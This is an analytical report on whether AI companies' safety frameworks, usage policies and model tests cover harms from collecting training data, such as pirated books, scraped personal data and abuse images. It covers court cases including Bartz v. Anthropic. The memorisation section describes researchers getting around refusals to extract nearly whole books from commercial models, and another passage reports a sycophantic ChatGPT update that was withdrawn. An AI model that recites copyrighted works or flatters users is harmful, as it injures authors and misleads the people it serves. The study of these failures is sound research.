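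Reciting a book is at least something a model does, and testers can measure it by giving the model the opening of a novel and checking how much of the rest it reproduces. It is arguable whether this makes the harm measurable in OpenAI's sense, because the test must track the potential for *severe* harm. It is also arguable whether the path to severe harm is plausible, because it is hard to see how reciting a novel could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

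The harm probably fails the "net new" criterion as well, since readers could already find pirated books online in 2021. A publisher might reply that a popular chatbot makes copying easier and cheaper, and OpenAI's definition does take account of scale and cost. The company can also limit further harm by blocking long quotations and compensating the author, so the harm is probably remediable.

Copying books from a shadow library fails the "net new" criterion more clearly. A company might want the books for frontier AI, but frontier AI does not enable the copying, which ordinary software can do. Even if a company one day had an AI agent collect the files, people could still do the same thing without it. The harm is therefore not net new, even if AI companies copy more books than anyone did before.

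The copying also fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires a test of a model's capabilities. No such test would detect a copied book that was never used for training. The copying is still measurable in the ordinary sense, because an auditor with access to the download records could count the files and identify the books, perhaps more precisely than OpenAI can estimate the risk of a biological attack.

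It is harder to say whether the copying is instantaneous or irremediable. The copying is complete when the download finishes, but authors may not lose money until later. A court can award compensation and a company can delete its files, but removing what a trained model has learned from a book is more difficult.

The data worker's injury is more likely to meet the severity criterion. OpenAI counts grave injury to thousands of people as severe, but does not specify whether this includes psychological injury. If it does, and if several thousand workers developed lasting trauma from the same kind of work, their injuries together could reach the threshold. The injuries might also count as irremediable if treatment could not fully repair them.

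But the injury still does not meet the "net new" criterion, because social media companies were already paying people to review violent material in 2021. It also fails the "measurable" criterion, because a medical assessment of the workers would not be a test of a model. It could arguably meet the "plausible" criterion, but only when a model produced the disturbing material, for example when workers rate its violent answers. A worker who removes violent web pages from a dataset could suffer the same injury before any frontier model was involved.

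### Why a lower severity threshold would not be enough

The frameworks' severity threshold excludes many harms that are not catastrophic, including output harms such as a model defaming one person or helping to defraud another. Because the threshold is not specific to data-sourcing harms, it may not fully explain why the frameworks omit them.

If OpenAI lowered its severity threshold from hundreds of billions of dollars to $1 million, a model that recited many popular books might meet it, and the company could measure the danger with the recitation test. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the harm was net new and whether it was remediable, but it could seriously debate including it. Copying the books to obtain training data would still not meet the criteria, because frontier AI does not enable the copying and no capability test measures it.

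If mass copying by AI companies cost publishers $300 billion, the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it would not be net new or measurable by testing a model. The size of a harm and its connection to a model's capabilities are therefore separate conditions, so a company that wanted to include harms from obtaining data would have to change more than the severity threshold.

Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks are not limited to catastrophes, but they too seem to exclude harms from obtaining data. The smaller harms they include, such as discrimination, come from a model's output.

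### When the harm happens

A company can apply a capability threshold only if it has a model to test or can predict what a future model will do. By the time it has a model to test, it has already obtained the data for that model's initial training.

The companies test models before release. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it outside the company, and checks later versions for meaningful new abilities. Meta typically repeats its tests as a model nears or completes training. OpenAI may test a version saved partway through development if it expects a severe risk before release. In September 2026, OpenAI explained that it had designated Astra as Critical only after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

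Suppose a company downloads a shadow library in January, starts training in March and tests the model in June. If the tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company can add safeguards or delay the release before any user has access. However, it can no longer prevent the copying, which happened five months earlier. Stopping the project might prevent further use of the books, but it would not undo the downloads.

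OpenAI has recently strengthened its controls at earlier stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes work that includes securing research environments and expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. Even the first review comes too late to affect how the company obtains the initial data.

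Forecasting starts earlier, and a company could do it before collecting any data. Meta sets out a model's expected capabilities, uses, benefits and computing needs, and compares it with similar models. OpenAI begins work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But a forecast that a model will be good at biology doesn't cover whether the company will pay for the textbooks used to train it. Meta's list doesn't include the sources of the training data.

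Timing matters less for harms that occur after a model exists, such as harms to data workers who spend months rating its answers. A company could test how often the model produces graphic violence before asking anyone to rate it, and use the results to protect the workers. But current thresholds measure whether a model can help with weapons or escape control, which has little to do with what the workers see.

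Some duties in the frameworks do not depend on testing a model. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This rule governs how Anthropic treats people, whatever its models can do. Anthropic included it to make itself more accountable for how it handles catastrophic risk. The policy makes no comparable promise to authors or data workers.

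## Which harms do usage policies and rules for model behaviour cover?

Usage policies and behaviour specifications cover many harms that the frontier safety frameworks leave out, including fraud, harassment, self-harm and copyright infringement. Neither governs how the company obtained its training data, but both address one possible consequence, a model reproducing text from that data.

### What users may not do

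The table compares four policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply from 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* applies from 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers models that developers can download and run themselves.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
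|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Threats, terrorism, and developing or buying weapons | Inciting violence, and designing weapons or the software that aims them | Terrorism and inciting violence; weapons not named | Violence, terrorism and illegal weapons |
| Child sexual abuse | All such material, AI-generated or not, and grooming | The same, and sexualizing minors in fiction | Any content relating to it | Soliciting, making, acquiring or spreading such material |
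| Self-harm | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | The same, and harmful idealization of body shapes | Facilitating self-harm | Suicide, cutting and eating disorders |
| Fraud | Fraud, scams, spam and impersonation | The same, and pyramid schemes, predatory lending and fake reviews | Fraud, scams and deceptive impersonation | Fraud, spam and impersonation |
| Discrimination | Not named; limits on scoring people and on automated decisions | Discriminatory practices based on race, caste, disability and other traits | Not named; a ban on hate speech and limits on automated decisions | Discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and services |
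| Privacy | Profiling people or spreading their private information without authorization | Collecting or sharing private information without permission | Using personal data without legally required consent | Collecting or inferring sensitive information without the legal right |
| Elections | Campaigning, lobbying, interference and discouraging voters | Deceiving voters and suppressing turnout | Deceptive claims about democratic processes | Not named; a ban on disinformation |
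| Intellectual property | Attempts to infringe it | Infringing or misappropriating it | Violating it | Infringing it, including through a product's outputs |

Meta has separate terms for developers who use its models through Meta's servers. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta last updated these terms on 5 August 2026.

Broadly similar policies can lead to different answers in particular cases. Suppose a political party wants to write honest leaflets for young renters. OpenAI bans all political campaigning. Anthropic has dropped its ban on personalised voter targeting and now forbids only deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. So the party could probably use Claude for the leaflets but not ChatGPT.

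Discrimination is another example. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, OpenAI requires a human to review the decision. But a manager who shares the model's bias could approve its ranking and still meet that requirement. Anthropic also requires human review, but it forbids the discrimination itself too. OpenAI does remind users that its rules do not replace their legal duties, which in many countries include not discriminating.

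Most of these harms are only partly in scope. The companies name them and look for them, but mostly reserve the right to act rather than commit to it. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its products, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic "may" warn a user or suspend their access, and OpenAI tells users that they may lose access.

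The clearest exception is child sexual abuse. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic commits to reporting what it detects to the relevant authorities.

The companies can also relax their rules. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception for a specific use. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, and Google may allow a use whose public benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

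### Rules about other people's training data

All four policies bind the user. Anthropic defines a user as anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use another company's app built on Claude. Google's restrictions apply to "your interactions" with its AI, and Meta's apply to anyone who uses Llama 4.

A usage policy can therefore forbid a user to gather training data in a way that it does not forbid the developer. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model on the books in a shadow library and asks ChatGPT to write a program that downloads them. If the download infringes copyright, the start-up has broken OpenAI's usage policy as well as the law. If OpenAI's own staff downloaded the same library with ordinary software, the policy would not apply, because they would not be using OpenAI's services. The privacy rules have the same limit. Anthropic forbids users to collect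 health data or non-public contact details without permission, but it does not apply that rule to details its own crawler might find.

The companies restrict how others obtain training data from them. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for a substitute model. The ban covers writing practice tasks, scoring answers and filtering data, even if the customer never trains the model. Anthropic forbids anyone from training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, and its terms of service also restrict crawling and scraping its services.

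OpenAI gives a safety reason for its rule: a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire the other model's abilities without its safeguards. This concern is reasonable, since a copy of a model that is good at biology might not refuse to help with a weapon. But the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and it covers only substitutes for OpenAI's products. OpenAI's rule for its customers shows that a company can write a detailed rule about the sources of training data and put it in a safety document, but its usage policies contain no equivalent rule for OpenAI's own conduct.

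### What the model should not do

A usage policy cannot prevent all copyright infringement, because a user may not know that an answer contains someone else's work. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* state that code its products generate may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source licences. A programmer who pastes such code into a product could break a licence they have never seen, so the company also needs rules for the model.

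The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the model to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". In one example, a user asks for the full lyrics of a popular song, and the model should decline to reproduce them but can offer a summary. The model may still work with text that the user has supplied. These versions contained no rule on how OpenAI should obtain the songs or books it trains on. OpenAI has since reorganized the document, so the wording may have changed.

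Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. It lists "intellectual property rights", along with privacy, education and creative work, among the many values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm. Claude must therefore decide whether a quotation is a fair use of a book or a substitute for buying it. Anthropic explains in the constitution that it first trains a network to predict a large amount of data, mostly text, but it does not explain where the text came from or whether its authors agreed to its use.

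This omission is less surprising than the one in the frameworks, because a behaviour specification is a set of instructions to a model. Those instructions can cover whether Claude recites a novel, but not whether Anthropic bought a copy.

### What the companies test before release

Developers report many tests of ordinary harms in their system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic described tests of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, and tests for child safety, political even-handedness and social bias. It also listed the general sources of the training data, such as public web pages and paid contractors, but did not assess whether it had treated those sources fairly.

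OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports similar tests. The company measured how often the model avoided producing hateful content, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and other material it disallows. It also tested for false statements, flattery and bias. Neither company published a minimum score on these tests below which it would withhold a model.

A poor result might still stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, it promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. This was a change, because OpenAI had released the update even though some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it did not specify how deceptive or unreliable a model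 would have to be for it to block a launch.

Meta goes further in connecting ordinary harms to the decision to release a model. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The report first addresses the catastrophic risks in Meta's framework, under which Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards.

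Meta then tests the assistant against its content rules, which cover dozens of categories, including violent crime, child safety and suicide. For each category, it keeps a set of test requests that it does not use in training, some direct and some deliberately ambiguous. Other AI models judge the answers, after Meta has checked their judgements against people's. Meta compares the share of answers that break the rules, called the violation rate, with an internal limit. Meta found that the assistant met its launch requirements in every category it assessed.

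Meta names and measures these harms and sets requirements that the assistant must meet before launch, so it covers them more fully than a usage policy does. But Meta publishes neither the violation rates nor the limits, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the requirements are. Meta also considers how competing assistants perform when it sets the limits. If every assistant gave poor answers about self-harm, a company could match its competitors and still have an unsafe product.

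When Meta does publish scores, a bad one does not necessarily delay the launch. One test measured whether models disclose information about a user in inappropriate contexts, for example by mentioning a health problem in a message to an employer. By a deliberately strict measure, Meta's Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the users' attributes in at least one such context. The figure was 82.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta released Muse Spark anyway, noting that the test included uses that its assistant did not yet offer.

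Meta's report has no heading on copyright or memorised text, though Meta does not name all of its content categories. The report does mention memorisation in a comparison of models on machine-learning competitions, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions from their training data. Meta noted this because it could make the models look more capable than they were, not because it might harm the people who wrote the solutions.

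OpenAI tested o1, a model it released in December 2024, for recitation, and reported in the model's card that o1 refused at or near 100% of the time when asked to reproduce training data. This is useful evidence of how o1 responds to the requests in the test, but it does not show how much text the model has memorised or whether a more persistent user could obtain it.

### How much of a book can a model recite?

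Models learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. They usually learn general patterns of language this way, but if a passage is common enough in the training data, a model may learn to predict it almost exactly. It can then reproduce the passage without access to the original text, which researchers call memorisation.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization in more than a dozen models whose weights are public. They used books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several companies have used for training. Because the weights were public, the researchers could give a model a short extract and calculate the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens word for word, instead of asking for the passage thousands of times and counting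 the successes.

To have a 50% chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986^50 is about 0.5. A model that gave each one a probability of 95% would succeed less than 8% of the time. High probabilities over many passages are therefore very unlikely to result from lucky guesses.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met the 50% standard for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size, met it for only about 4%. Cooper and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. However, even the largest models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. These findings don't support the claim that models are simply compressed libraries, or the claim that they retain only general patterns.

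Companies that sell access to a model can add refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested whether these safeguards stop four commercial models from reciting books. They first checked whether each model would continue a short extract from a book, then repeatedly asked it for more. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost exactly. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

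| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures do not rank the models fairly. All four are well behind current models, and their successors may have better safeguards. But the study shows that a company's safeguards did not reliably prevent recitation in 2025, and that a model that refuses an ordinary request may still have memorised nearly a whole book.

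The low figure of 4% for GPT-4.1 measures how much text the researchers obtained before the model refused to continue. The model may have memorised much more. People outside the company cannot always tell whether a model never learned a book or is refusing to recite it.

A model's ability to recite a book also doesn't show how the company obtained it. Fans quote popular novels on many websites, so a model could learn long passages without its developer ever downloading the book from a shadow library. A company could also download a little-known novel from a shadow library, train on it once and end up with a model that can't recite any of it. An extraction test can suggest that a text was in the training data, but tracing where the text came from requires the company's records.

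### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has since considered whether memorisation itself infringes copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely accurately in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was a copy in the legal sense. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception did not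 cover lasting copies inside a model.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, since the users had asked only simple questions. OpenAI's usage policy can forbid customers to infringe copyright, but on the court's reasoning it cannot make them responsible for lyrics that the model reproduces when they simply ask for them.

The Munich ruling came from a court of first instance and could be appealed. OpenAI said at the time that it disagreed and was considering its next steps. Courts elsewhere may also take a different view of what a model contains. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, which in Munich included lyrics that the model could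 reproduce.

### What an output filter can and cannot fix

An output filter typically compares a model's answer with a collection of copyrighted works and blocks the answer if too long a passage matches. If it works, it prevents a real harm, because readers cannot use the model as a free substitute for those works. But it may also block a legitimate quotation or miss a close translation. A company can enforce the filter only on its own service, so anyone who downloads a model like Llama 3.1 70B can run the model without it.

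Even a perfect filter would block only the last of several possible copies. If a company downloads a novel from a shadow library, it makes the first copy on its own computers. If a model then memorises the novel in training, that may be a second, at least on the Munich court's reasoning. An answer that recites the first chapter to a user would be the third.

The company would have to change the model to deal with the second copy, for example by retraining it without the novel. Dealing with the first would have required buying or licensing the book, or not using it. The code of practice under the EU AI Act accordingly treats infringing outputs and the collection of protected works as separate matters.

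## What harms come from collecting training material, and how do developers answer for them?

Developers collecting training material can do harm by copying protected works, gathering personal data, or picking up images of abuse along with ordinary web pages. So far, courts and regulators have done more than company policies to determine who is responsible for these harms. Most of the evidence concerns copying, because lawsuits have forced companies to disclose how they obtained books and articles.

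### Copying and fair use

Copying a copyrighted work generally requires the owner's permission. The main American exception is *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work is used, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

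An author can lose money in several ways. A developer that takes her novel from a shadow library has not paid for a copy, and may not have paid for a licence to train on it. If the model then writes cheap novels in the same genre, she may lose readers to them even though the model never reproduces a line of her work. Judges disagree about which of these losses count legally.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

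The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had been trying to build a central library of "all the books in the world", as the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, quotes from the court's order. It downloaded more than seven million books from shadow libraries, which *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) identifies as Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought millions of print books, including some it already had as pirated files. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic tore off the bindings, scanned every page and stored the scans.

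Judge William Alsup issued that order on 23 June 2025. He held that training was fair use because a language model learns from books to write something different. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes his comparison of the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not have to decide whether such copies would be lawful.

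He also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had replaced each print book with a digital copy that took up less space and was easier to search, and had not passed the copies on. By this reasoning, a company that bought a second-hand copy of a novel, scanned it and trained on it would owe the novelist nothing.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently because Anthropic kept it for a different purpose. It stored the books permanently for general use, whether or not it would ever train on them, so the fact that training was transformative could not excuse the library. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, points out that Alsup did not rule on the harder case of a company that downloads a pirated book solely to train on it. Alsup said he doubted that a company could justify such a download if it could have bought the book.

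A trial on damages was due in December 2025, but the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. American law allows awards of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest sums for wilful infringement, so $3,000 is four times the minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum. Lawyers' fees, expenses and a reserve for administration take about $122 million of the settlement. That leaves about $2,860 per work, which an author may have to share with a publisher.

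Some authors objected that the settlement paid too little. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that these authors had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial, according to the Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million.

The works in the settlement are a small fraction of the seven million files Anthropic downloaded, partly because a book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Authors whose books didn't qualify receive nothing from the fund but can still sue. The settlement also leaves authors free to sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

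Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, except any it has a duty to preserve. It told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on those two collections. Some press accounts conflict with this. For example, the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic's statement is a party's account, not a finding by the court. If the statement is correct, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for a harm that no test of a released Claude model could have detected.

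Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April 2026. The parties agree that the settlement has taken effect, assuming the court does not allow a late appeal. The Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site gave 15 November 2026 as the latest expected date for the first payments. Owners who disagree about how to divide the money for a work will have to wait longer to be paid. Some authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic separately, and those cases continue.

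### Kadrey v. Meta and the market for books

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district reached a similar result for different reasons. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that they had no evidence of such harm, and Meta won.

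Chhabria warned that better-prepared authors might succeed with an argument called *market dilution*. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 books a year to 6,000 after AI-generated romances flood online shops, though none of them copies a sentence of hers. Chhabria would be willing to count the 4,000 lost sales against fair use if training on books like hers made those romances possible. Alsup had rejected much the same argument, saying that authors could not complain if teaching schoolchildren to write well produced more competing books.

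Alsup's comparison fits the traditional aim of copyright, which protects an author's expression and not her market share. It fits less well with the scale of the technology, since a model can produce far more novels than a class of schoolchildren could. Dilution would be hard to prove even in a court that accepted the theory. The novelist would have to separate the effect of AI-generated books from that of ordinary changes in taste, and perhaps also show that the model would have written worse romances without books like hers.

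The case against Meta continues over how it obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people usually send pieces of a file to others while downloading it. In March 2026 Chhabria allowed the authors to add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement by uploading pieces of the books. Meta replies that the uploading was part of its fair use. TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* reports Meta's explanation that one of the shadow libraries, Anna's Archive, offered its data in bulk only through BitTorrent. The authors object that Meta raised this defence too late.

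Meta faces a similar claim from Strike 3 Holdings, a producer of adult films. Strike 3 alleges that nearly 2,400 films were downloaded through 47 of Meta's internet addresses between 2018 and 2025, in automated patterns. Meta suggests that individuals may have downloaded them for private viewing. It also asked the court to dismiss the case because Strike 3 had not specified which models had trained on the films. Judge Eumi Lee refused in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*, because Strike 3 was suing over the downloading and sharing itself. A copyright owner can therefore sue over a data-sourcing harm without first proving how the developer used the data. The court has not yet decided whether Meta did what Strike 3 alleges.

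### The main cases in late 2026

Only one federal appeals court has ruled on fair use in AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, wanted to build a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database of American law. Westlaw's editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes, and Thomson Reuters declined to license them. Ross then hired a contractor, which used thousands of headnotes to write roughly 25,000 practice questions with answers, and Ross trained its tool on them. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

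The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Ross could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free to copy, but the headnotes were easier to use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The court also attributed the contractor's copying to Ross, so a developer that buys its data from someone else may still be liable. The case has gone back to Delaware for trial on the remaining issues and damages.

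The ruling may not help authors much against companies that build chatbots, because the court distinguished Ross's tool, which could only find existing passages, from models that generate new text. The court's treatment of licensing may matter more. It counted Ross's failure to pay for training data as a harm to Thomson Reuters, since a market for such licences was growing. A chatbot developer can object that this reasoning is circular, because nobody loses a licence fee if the law does not require a licence. The court did not have to answer that objection for a highly transformative use.

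The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other publishers have joined it. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide key questions without a trial. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for the judge's ruling.

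OpenAI argues that training on articles was transformative and that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats them. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. If the figure is right, it is good evidence that few people use ChatGPT to read copied articles. But it does not measure how often ChatGPT gives readers the substance of an article in other words, leaving them no reason to visit the newspaper.

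The publishers' brief covers both training and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their argument that neither is fair use and that they never gave OpenAI an implied licence. Internal documents have strengthened their case on market harm. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that the head of ChatGPT described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Microsoft recorded 83–93% fewer clicks to two publishers' sites from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. However, such losses may come largely from retrieval, since a chatbot could summarize this morning's news without having trained on it.

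UK courts have not yet decided whether training infringes copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes this lack of proof partly to Stability's limited records. Getty also dropped its claim about the images the model produced after Stability agreed to block certain prompts.

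The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the model. The High Court ruled that it had not, because the model did not store the photographs. In December 2025 a judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* in November 2026, the week of the Court of Appeal hearing. If Getty loses, a developer could train abroad on British photographs and sell the model in Britain without infringing copyright there, at least if the model stores no copies.

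### The developers' case for training

Developers argue that a model mostly takes from a book things copyright has never protected, such as facts, grammar and common ways of telling a story. A student may learn these from a library book without paying the author again. Developers also say it is hard in practice to ask permission from millions of owners, many of whom nobody can trace. If the law required a licence for every web page, only the richest companies might afford a large training set.

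The American government supports the developers. In a September 2026 filing in the New York Times case, the Justice Department argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. The department added that models help officials analyse facts relevant to national security. The Times replied that AI companies can thrive while paying fairly for what they use.

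Developers have a serious argument for training on books. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that it was transformative, although they disagreed about market harm, and people find the resulting models useful. But this argument does not easily justify piracy. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books, so it could have obtained many of the pirated ones lawfully, and the public gets much the same benefit from a model whose developer paid for its books.

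### Personal data

A crawler that copies web pages also copies what people have written there about themselves and each other. Someone who describes her illness in a public patient forum may expect other patients to read the post but not expect a company to store it for training, and she is unlikely to find out if one does.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), by Rachel Hong and colleagues, confirms that sensitive material gets into large collections. The researchers examined a small sample of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found passports, credit cards and job applications, and many faces that the creators' blurring software had missed. Their audit cannot show how much of this material any particular company's filters remove.

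Under European data protection law, a company may use personal data without consent if its aim is lawful, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. This legal basis is called *legitimate interests*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, accepted in December 2024 that developers could rely on it for training, depending on the facts. The French regulator, CNIL, took a similar position on scraping in June 2025 and recommended safeguards such as avoiding sites whose operators object and deleting irrelevant sensitive data.

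An early test was Meta's plan to train on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, with a form for users to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked for changes and then let the training go ahead in May 2025. That month, a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused after a preliminary review, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis.

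Both decisions favour letting people opt out over asking them first. This is practical for a company with billions of users, but it leaves the effort to people who may not know they have a choice. It also works badly for third parties. For example, a man who has never used Facebook may not know that his sister mentioned his divorce in a public post.

Regulators have been stricter with Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs of faces to build a search tool for police forces and other clients. The British regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal, an appeal court, decided that it did. Clearview, unlike Meta, wanted to identify individuals, so its stricter treatment suggests that regulators look closely at what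 a company means to do with scraped data.

### Abusive material

A company that scrapes billions of files cannot have people check each one, so it may collect illegal images without knowing. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions that a German non-profit published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

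In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse among the links, or about one in every 1.8 million. Possessing such images is a crime, so instead of downloading and inspecting them, he used software to pick out likely candidates and compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the suspected images. The true total was probably higher than 3,226, because fingerprints miss new images and many of the links had stopped working.

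Copying such an image creates another record of a child's abuse, and many victims suffer from knowing that the images still circulate. A model trained on them may also become better at generating new ones, which is an output harm.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links with the help of child protection groups. It could not recall the copies others had already made, or change the models they had trained. In April 2024 several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, agreed to principles drawn up by Thorn, a child protection charity, and All Tech Is Human, another non-profit. The developers promised to check their training data for child sexual abuse material, remove it and report confirmed cases.

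Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon, using such checks, had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for AI training during the previous year. Amazon said it removed them before training. But it did not tell the American clearing house for such reports where the items came from, which made it harder for investigators to find the people responsible or remove the originals.

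### What the companies publish about their data

Developers answer for these harms in separate documents and contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, which commits them to having a copyright policy but only encourages them to publish a summary of it. California and the EU also require summaries of training data. These summaries tend to describe sources in broad categories, so a novelist may learn that a company used books but not whether it used hers.

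Outsiders may struggle to get a full list of training material even in court. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing about magazines in Meta's training data. Meta had disclosed nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful".

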